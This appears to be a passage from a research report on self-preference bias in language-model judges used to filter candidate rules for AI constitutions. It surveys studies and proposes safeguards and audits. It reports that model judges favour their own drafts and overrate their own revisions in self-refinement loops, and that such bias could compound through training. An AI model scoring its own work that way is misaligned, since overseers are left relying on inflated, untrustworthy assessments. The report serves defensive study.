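The clearest case is a pipeline that uses the same scores twice. Suppose it applies one cutoff to both A's rules and others' rules, keeping 10% of others' rules, then raises the cutoff until only 1% of the original number remain. The overall selection ratio is 1.67, the same as if the pipeline had applied the stricter cutoff at the start. Multiplying the two ratios from the table would wrongly give 1.40 × 1.67 = 2.34. If the same judge scores the rules again before the second cutoff, the ratio probably falls between 1.67 and 2.34, because the judge makes new random errors but keeps the same preferences.

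A later fair filter can undo part of an earlier bias. Suppose A submits 100 good rules and 100 weak ones, and the other writers together submit the same. A biased judge passes 90 good and 30 weak rules by A, but only 80 good and 10 weak rules by the others, so the selection ratio is 120/90 ≈ 1.33. People then review the surviving rules and keep only the good ones, which leaves 90 by A and 80 by the others. The ratio falls to about 1.13 because more of A's surviving rules were weak. But the review can't bring back the 20 good rules by the other writers that the judge rejected.

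In this example, the other writers' surviving rules are better on average than A's. But Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a stronger bias toward A doesn't always raise the average quality of the other writers' surviving rules. Suppose rules by A and by a nurse are each worth 1, 5, 9 or 13 points, with equal probability. If a judge chooses the nurse's rule only when it is worth more than twice as much as A's, the nurse's chosen rules average 10 points. If the judge requires more than three times as much, they average only 9. The stricter requirement stops the nurse's 13-point rule from beating A's 5-point rule, but still allows her 5-point rule to beat A's 1-point rule.

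Real differences in quality can also outweigh the bonus. Suppose the other writers' rules are better than A's by half a standard deviation, and the judge gives A's rules a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. If A wrote half the pool and the cutoff passes 10% of the other rules, A will have about 36% of the shortlist, compared with about 27% without the bonus. A's share falls from 50% to 36% even though the filter is biased toward A, so the share alone can't show whether a filter is fair.

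In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, even judges with some of the weakest answers favored their own. But answers from two Qwen models had average ranks of 6.5 and 7.0 out of eight, so moving one up by the study's average of 1.22 places would usually still leave it outside a shortlist of three.

If family A writes the whole pool, its share stays at 100% through every filter, and a selection ratio between families is undefined. But a judge that prefers familiar wording could still favor A's typical drafts over its unusual ones, and this bias would compound just as a bias between two groups of writers does. For example, if 70% of A's drafts are typical and each of three successive filters favors them by 55 to 45, the unusual drafts will fall from 30% of the pool to 19% of the shortlist.

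Some indirect evidence suggests that model judges undervalue unusual work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues in which models' reviews of research papers focused less on novelty than experts' reviews did. The nearest case for rules is Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, where a single model wrote and voted on everything in each session. The researchers recorded the votes on each clause and measured how far its text was from human constitutions and digital-rights law. Their data could show whether clauses further from human law drew more dissent, although such clauses aren't necessarily unusual for the model that wrote them.

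### Refining a rule over several rounds

A pipeline can also have a model improve its own rules before they reach the next filter. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of loop, known as self-refinement, with six models on translation, writing and mathematics. In each round, the model lists the faults in a text it has written and revises it, but keeps the revision only if it gives the new version a higher score.

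In the translation task, a perfect text scored 0, and each error cost 1 or 5 points, down to a minimum of −25. To see how far models overrated their translations from Yoruba into English, the researchers subtracted a human rater's scores from the models' own:

| Model | Overrating before refinement (points) | Overrating after ten rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
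| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The rater, a graduate student who scored 50 translations per model at each stage, found no measurable improvement in quality. In one example, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 instead wrote about four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but kept the main errors. Its own score rose from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

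The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automated measure. A candidate rule could likewise become smoother over several rounds without becoming a better rule. Refinement can still help. In the writing task, where models had to use about 30 given concepts, the texts covered more of them for about five rounds, but the models overestimated the improvement.

Overrating can increase without an increase in self-preference. The loop keeps a revision whenever its score rises, whether the text improved or the judge mistakenly scored it too high. These mistakes build up, so a judge would increasingly overrate the texts the loop keeps even if its errors were random and unrelated to who wrote the text.

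The same problem affects another experiment in the paper, where three open models scored between 1 and 32 of their own translations of each sentence. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, overrating rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points for Llama 2 and from 14.8 to 18.5 for a DeepSeek model. For a Mixtral model, it fell at first, then rose to 18.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to a bias that grows when a model picks its best candidate from a larger pool. But if 32 candidates are equally good and a judge's errors are random and normally distributed, the top-scoring one will be overrated by about two standard deviations of the error on average. In a rule pipeline, this would favor any writer who submits many versions of the same rule, unless the pipeline merges them before scoring.

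A paraphrasing experiment comes closer to testing whether models prefer their own style. Researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reword 100 translations from a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations. Rewording lowered the quality, but all three models scored it as an improvement. The setup resembles a pipeline in which a model rewrites people's proposals and then scores them. The experiment doesn't show that authorship caused the effect, because the rewording may have made errors harder to notice. Having each model score the other models' versions would help separate these explanations.

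Outside feedback can keep the bias from compounding. When a different model with access to a correct translation listed the errors, the translations improved and the overrating was much smaller. Candidate rules have no correct version to compare against, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. Overrating also varied with model size, leveling off after about five rounds in the largest Llama 2 model but continuing to grow in the two smaller ones.

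Later studies have found related problems in other loops. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found political bias growing over repeated cycles, even when they controlled for model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on model-written text. The survey also discusses Ratchet, a method by Zhang and colleagues for systems that maintain a library of their own skills and retire those that don't work. If the judge marks failures as successes too often, running more trials doesn't help the system retire the right skills. A list of adopted rules could have the same problem if a biased judge decides which rules to remove.

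### When adopted rules train the next model

The loop can also extend beyond a single pipeline. In Constitutional AI, an adopted document helps train a model. If that model then drafts and judges the next version, the rules that survived the last round could influence both the new candidates and how the model judges them.

To see how much this could matter, suppose A writes half of the original pool, and each round has three filters that favor its rules by 55 to 45. In one version of the calculation, A's share of each new pool equals its share of the last shortlist. In the other, half of each new pool comes from fresh drafts, split equally between A and the other writers.

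| Round | A's share of the shortlist, no fresh drafts | A's share of the shortlist, half fresh drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 77% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 74% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% |

A's share approaches 100% without fresh drafts, however small the bias, but levels off at about 75% with them. The calculation probably exaggerates how closely a new pool would resemble the last shortlist, since a model learns from far more than a few adopted rules.

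Evidence for each step in this loop is limited. In the preference leakage study, a judge's preference persisted through one generation of training, at least for long answers. But nobody has shown that training a model to follow a rule makes it prefer that rule's wording when it later judges. Developers could test this by training copies of a model on differently worded versions of the same rules, then having each copy choose between the wordings.

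The procedure by Ramji and colleagues is the closest thing to such a loop for rules. A model trains on revisions guided by its own principles and then proposes new principles. In the version with clustering, the researchers replace each principle in the training data with the most similar representative principle, so the clustering affects what the model learns to write in the next round.

The models increasingly reused existing principles, which shows that the range of principles can narrow without a biased judge. It doesn't show one family displacing another, because each model worked only with its own principles. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that self-improving models could end up optimizing for their own preferences instead of the task. Xu, Li and Jiang similarly suggest that repeated hiring cycles could entrench the résumé styles that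 popular models favor. Both predictions are plausible, but neither study tested them.

### Evidence from research ideas

The closest measured comparison to a full rule pipeline is a study of research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to draft ideas and to rank them. This was much like drafting and filtering rules, except that the finished proposals were around 1,000 words long.

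Claude wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. The prompt gave it the titles of earlier ideas and asked it not to repeat them. An embedding model removed any idea that was too similar to an earlier one, which left only about 200 per topic. The number of distinct ideas leveled off as Claude kept writing.

A model family's share of the pool should be counted after duplicates are merged. If people had added 200 distinct ideas on a topic, Claude would have written 95% of the pool before merging but only half of it afterward. However, merging can also remove a distinct point that resembles many model drafts, as with the nurse's rule about seeing a doctor.

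The surviving ideas went through five rounds of pairwise comparisons. In each round, Claude compared ideas with similar scores, and the one it judged better gained a point. The researchers had chosen Claude because it was the best of three models at telling accepted from rejected conference papers, with 71.4% accuracy. But it agreed with expert reviewers on which of the study's ideas were good only 53.3% of the time, where 50% is chance. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

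To see how much the model's ranking mattered, the first author also chose 49 ideas from the same pool, all of which Claude had written. Only 17 of them were among the 49 that Claude had chosen. Blind reviewers gave the author's choices an average overall score of 5.34 out of 10, compared with 4.85 for Claude's choices and 4.68 for ideas by human experts. Since Claude wrote the whole pool, the difference between the two selections came from the filtering. That difference is fairly small and depends on one person's choices.

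This experiment can't measure whether Claude prefers its own ideas to other writers', because Claude wrote every idea in the ranking. Claude may have ranked its most typical drafts higher, but the study didn't test this. To measure self-preference, a similar experiment would need a pool of rules written by several model families and by people, with each family ranking the whole pool.

The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, but a follow-up study shows why such ratings need checking. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas by experts or a model, and reviewers then rated the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the changes in score:

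| Measure | Change for the model's ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts' (6.00 against 4.83). Afterward, the experts' ideas scored higher (4.78 against 4.13), though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers were people, so replacing a model judge with people would not have prevented the mistake.

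Candidate rules could have the same problem, because a judge usually sees only a rule's wording. Testing a rule the way one tests an idea by carrying it out would mean having a model follow it in many conversations and asking people to rate the model's behavior. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a weaker test, checking rules against choices that people have already made. A pipeline that scores only the wording could select rules that sound good, round after round, without testing whether they work.

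## Safeguards and how well they work

Designers of a pipeline can change which model judges, what it sees, how it reaches a verdict, or how its scores are used. They can also involve people where a judge's preferences do the most damage. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards on answers and code, but not on candidate rules, so each one needs some adapting.

### Panels of judges

Replacing a judge with one from an unrelated family removes one family's advantage and leaves any preference for model-written text in place. A judge panel spreads the decision over several families instead. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins took the largest judge from each of five families and let a majority decide whether an answer met a criterion. The table shows the false-pass ratio for each member's own code, where 1 means no favoritism:

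| Whose code | Judged by that model alone | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first four drops are statistically clear, but the small rise for Qwen is not. None of the five changes on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, is statistically clear.

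GPT-5 has one of the five votes, so its own faulty code passes only if at least two other judges pass it. Much of the remaining 4.2 therefore probably comes from bugs that several judges miss rather than from GPT-5's favoritism. Shared errors reduce a panel's effective size, as the title of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to accurate judges and partly to a mix of model families. Their regression over 2,497 possible panels doesn't support this. As they describe it, the regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's majority vote. More accurate panels also had higher average ratios, while their explanation would require lower ones.

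A majority vote reduces a preference held by one judge, but it can amplify a preference that all the judges share. Suppose five judges err independently, and a Qwen judge picks a Qwen rule 57% of the time over an equally good rule from a family outside the panel, while the other four pick it 50% of the time. The Qwen judge decides the result only when the others split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. The panel therefore picks the Qwen rule 50% + 0.375 × 7% ≈ 52.6% of the time, which removes most of the advantage. If instead all five judges pick a model-written rule over an equally good one by a nurse 65% of the time, the majority picks the model's rule 76% of the time. Averaging the judges' support would keep the figure at 65%, but no way of combining these five judges brings it down to 50%.

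The choice of panel members also matters. Awuni and colleagues compared various panels with a reference panel of one judge from each of four model families. When one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1%, and dropping one family from the reference panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4%. These figures measure differences from the reference panel rather than errors, and some of the changes may have been improvements, because the models matched the two human annotators on only 57.1% of the items where the annotators agreed with each other.

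One way to limit self-preference is to exclude judges from decisions about their own model family. A side experiment by Pombal and colleagues suggests this would matter. Their reference verdicts on medical answers came from a five-family panel that included GPT-OSS 120B. Measured against that panel, GPT-OSS showed no self-preference (a ratio of 1.00). When the researchers removed its family from the panel, the ratio rose to 1.26. In a pairwise comparison, the families of both models that wrote the rules would have to be excluded, so that one rule doesn't lose a vote biased in its favor while the other keeps one.

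Removing the criteria that caused the most disagreement among a panel of judges reduced self-preference on IFEval. A rule-drafting body shouldn't simply do the same, because its judges may disagree most about criteria like fairness, which are too important to drop. It could instead send the disputed verdicts to people, though this would miss any preference that all the judges share.

### Reasoning before the verdict

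Three studies tested whether judges favor themselves less when they reason before answering, and they seem to disagree.

Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced harmful self-preference in mathematics. On MATH500, the harmful rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 29.5% to 22.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained to reason at length did better still, with rates between 15% and 35%. However, these models apparently also wrote the answers that counted as their own, so they failed on different problems, and longer reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The gain was smaller on factual questions, where Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 48.1% to 41.2%.

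Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, which asks whether a judge votes for its own wrong answers more often than for other models' wrong answers. The figures below are average probabilities on MATH500. The columns for other models' answers follow from subtracting the published surplus:

| Judge | No reasoning: own wrong answers | No reasoning: others' wrong answers | Reasoning: own wrong answers | Reasoning: others' wrong answers |
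|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 40.3% | 46.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | 38.5% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | 16.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | 29.4% | 25.0% |

Reasoning made both Qwen judges much better at rejecting other models' mistakes but no better at rejecting their own. Qwen2.5-7B's surplus doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 points. A judge that works through the problem again probably repeats its original mistake and then sees that the answer it is judging matches. The comparison is rough because the Qwen figures without reasoning rest on fewer than 30 cases each, and those with reasoning on more than 120. Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent across models and tasks, which seems right.

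Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned when checking IFEval criteria. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, but the intervals were far too wide to show a difference. When Claude moved from its default setting to low effort, its share of correct verdicts rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. Raising the effort further changed little.

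Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge's own wrong answer won. They treated a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped, which helps explain why Qwen2.5-7B's rate with reasoning is 19.3% in their study and 46.6% in the rerun. The other two studies compared a judge's errors about its own text with its errors about others' text. If reasoning removes many errors about others' text but few about the judge's own, the judge becomes more accurate but relatively more biased. Pombal and colleagues also mostly compared different amounts of reasoning, while the other studies compared some reasoning with none.

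The relative measure is the one that matters for a shortlist, because rules compete for places. A judge also has less to reason from when it assesses rules. It can recalculate a sum, but it can't calculate whether "Be warm and respectful in every conversation" is a good rule. It may instead reason from its own view of how an assistant should behave, which it probably also used to write its own drafts. Written reasons are still useful because a person can read them and object.

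### Rewriting text to hide its author

If a judge favors a style it recognizes, the pipeline can disguise that style. Mahbub and Feng tested this with synonym replacement and paraphrasing. Roytburg and colleagues reran Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension setup and found that only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, voted for its own wrong answers more often than for other models' wrong answers (by 6.5 points). The other two voted for their own less often. So a drop in the raw rate at which judges vote for their own answers on this task would not prove that rewriting had removed any favoritism.

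In the preference leakage experiments, rewriting the answers at best roughly halved the gap between the GPT and Gemini judges.

Rewriting a rule can change what it requires, while a changed word in a long answer rarely matters. The nurse's rule from the earlier example was "Refer questions about medication doses to a pharmacist." A model might turn it into "Suggest that users with medication questions talk to a pharmacist." This version is weaker, because it suggests a pharmacist instead of referring the user to one, and broader, because it also covers side effects and prices. "Send dosage questions to a pharmacist" keeps the meaning but changes almost as many words, so a similarity score can't reliably tell the two rewrites apart.

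People could test each disguised paraphrase on a few cases, such as questions about a dose, a side effect, or a dose for a dog. The paraphrase fails if it requires the assistant to do something different from the original rule in any of them. The judge should also see only the paraphrase, while the shortlist contains the original. A bad paraphrase could then keep a rule off the shortlist but couldn't end up in the adopted document. This safeguard is limited because rules are mostly content, and even a perfect paraphrase doesn't remove a judge's preference for certain content.

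### Correcting the scores or the judge

Statistical correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its verdicts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, start from Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

change = *K* × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one comparison counts. With *K* = 32, a win over an equally rated opponent adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. UDA trains a small neural network to set *K* separately for each comparison and to replace the result with a number between 0 and 1. The network sees how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winner closely resembles the judge's own answer, the network might set *K* to 20 and the result to 0.6, so that the win adds only 2 points.

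The network learns, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average ratings of all the judges. Before correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterward, the range was 15% below to 4% above. This mainly shows that the training worked, since agreement was the training target. The more informative test used 100 new prompts with human annotations. On these, the average correlation between judges' ratings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

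Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA's consensus carries any bias most of the judges share, and that UDA may make an unusually good judge less accurate by pulling it toward the rest. If a nurse writes a rule and all but one of the judges favor model-written text, UDA could increase the bias against the nurse's rule by pulling the remaining judge toward the others. UDA also requires every judge to write its own answer to each prompt. It rates models using many answers from each, whereas a rule pipeline has to rate individual rules using only a few comparisons each.

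A simpler correction would measure each judge's extra support for its own family and subtract it from later scores. This would correct the average bias but not individual verdicts, and a bias measured on medical rules may not hold for rules about politics. Awuni and colleagues note that recent work on mitigation, including work by Yang and colleagues, finds that reliability depends on the judge, the prompt and the method of control. A correction therefore needs retesting whenever any of these changes.

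Activation steering changes the judge model's internal activations while it runs. Ackerman and Panickssery used it to make a model claim or deny authorship, and Roytburg and several co-authors used it to suppress self-preference in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). It needs no retraining, but it needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

In a later paper, Roytburg and colleagues found that most of a judge's votes for its own losing answers occur because the judge finds the question difficult. A pattern extracted from those votes may therefore represent confusion more than favoritism, and they warn that interventions risk targeting the wrong cases. A convincing test would show that the judge no longer favors its own losing answers over other models' losing answers as much, but still picks its own answer when it is better.

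### Human checks and records

Scoring candidate rules against people's past choices, as Inverse Constitutional AI does, is probably the most useful single change, because it greatly reduces the influence of the judge model's own preferences. The judge still has to interpret each rule, so organizations that rely on this method should use judges from at least two model families, and should treat a rule as unclear if its score depends on which model interprets it.

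Keeping the original wording and a log of removed rules makes the other checks possible, though it doesn't change which rules survive. For every candidate, the log would hold the original text, the writer, any model that edited it, the group it joined, each judge's verdict and the step at which it was dropped. With these records, anyone can calculate a selection ratio for each filter and recover an exception that was lost when rules were merged. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since people's own words can identify them.

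People can check a filter by reviewing a random sample of the rules it rejected, which normally nobody reads. Suppose a pipeline rejects 900 rules and people read 100 of them at random. If they find none worth keeping, the true share could still be about 3%, or 27 rules. Reviewing a sample can therefore show that a filter isn't failing badly, but it won't recover every good rule the filter rejected.

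A check for bias should sample rules from different writers. Suppose reviewers read 50 rejected rules written by models in the judge's family and 50 by other writers, without knowing who wrote them, and would have kept 4 of the first set and 12 of the second. The gap is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. It could reflect bias, or the other writers may have submitted more good rules, in which case even a fair filter would discard more of them. Including rules that passed solves this problem, because reviewers can then estimate what share of each group's good rules got through. Mixing the two also keeps reviewers from knowing which rules the model rejected.

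### Reserved places

A pipeline can also set aside places on the shortlist for rules by people, or by model families that don't supply the judge. In this invented example, a judge gives model-written rules one extra point out of ten, and the shortlist has four places:

| Rule | Judge's score | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Model 2 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Model 3 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
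| Model 4 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Nurse | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Teacher | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Without reserved places, the four model-written rules fill the shortlist, and their true scores total 29.5. With one place reserved for a person's rule, the nurse's rule replaces Model 4 and the total rises to 30.1. With two reserved places, the teacher's rule also replaces Model 3, and the total falls to 29.9.

The obvious objection is that a quota admits weaker rules. It certainly can. If the judge had no bias, its scores would be correct, and the reserved place would swap a rule worth 7.8 for one worth 7.4. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of biased selection supplies the reply: when a judge underrates a group, the group's best excluded candidate may be better than the last candidate who got in. In the example,

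gain from one reserved place = bonus − gap in the judge's scores = 1.0 − (7.8 − 7.4) = 0.6

A reserved place improves the shortlist when the bias is larger than the score gap between the rule given that place and the rule it displaces. A body can estimate the bias from an audit and calculate the gap from the scores, instead of arguing about quotas in general.

Reserving a shortlist place for a human-written rule is hard to justify on quality alone when people wrote very few of the candidates. Suppose people wrote 10 rules in a pool of 1,000, the quality of all the rules follows the same normal distribution, and the shortlist has ten places. The best human rule will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, while the tenth-best of the other 990 will be about 2.3 above. A bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one used earlier for family preference, is far too small to justify replacing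 the second with the first. Collecting more rules from people would help more than a reserved place, and so would merging the model's repeated drafts before scoring.

There are also reasons besides quality to hear from people whom a policy affects, and a shortlisted rule may still be rejected. If people make the final decision, a weak rule in a reserved place takes them only a little time to read. Adding an eleventh place to the shortlist instead of reserving the tenth avoids displacing another rule. However, reserved places depend on participants being honest about who wrote their rules. A participant who submits a chatbot's rule as their own takes up the place meant to protect human wording.

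### An audit for a rule-drafting body

Awuni and colleagues end their study with five checks for panels of model judges. A body that drafts rules could adapt them as follows, using a trial set in which several model families and some people each write one rule per issue:

1. Measure each judge's family preference with the column-wise score, not the row-wise one.
2. Check the panel against the list of drafters. No family that wrote many of the candidates should also hold many of the votes, and a model trained on another family's text should count as a relative.
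3. Judge every pair in both orders and publish the share of verdicts that reverse. A rate clearly above 50% points to position bias. A panel of Gemma judges alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mostly, it seems, because Gemma followed position.
4. Record how predictable each rule is to each judge, where the model allows it. If a judge finds its own family's rules much more predictable than equally good rules by others, people should review its close decisions.
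5. Rebuild the shortlist with each judge family left out in turn. Any rule that gains or loses its place when one family leaves should go to people for a decision.

These checks miss a preference that all the models share, so the body also needs some human judges, at least on a sample, and the review of rejected rules. It should run the checks on the merging step too.

The four-family study also helps in estimating how many issues an audit needs. With 194 prompts, the margin of error for each family was about 3 percentage points. A repeat with smaller judges and 66 prompts still detected an average family preference of 6.6 points, but couldn't clearly establish it for Qwen or Llama individually. About 70 issues might therefore be enough to learn whether a panel shows family preference, while 200 would help to show which judge is causing it. Both figures assume that family preference is as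 strong for rules as for answers, and if it is weaker, the audit will need more issues.

The body should write down its criteria for excluding a judge before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could keep removing judges until it got the shortlist it wanted. Awuni and colleagues set their criteria in advance and dropped a fifth model, Falcon 40B, because 88.5% of its verdicts were ties.
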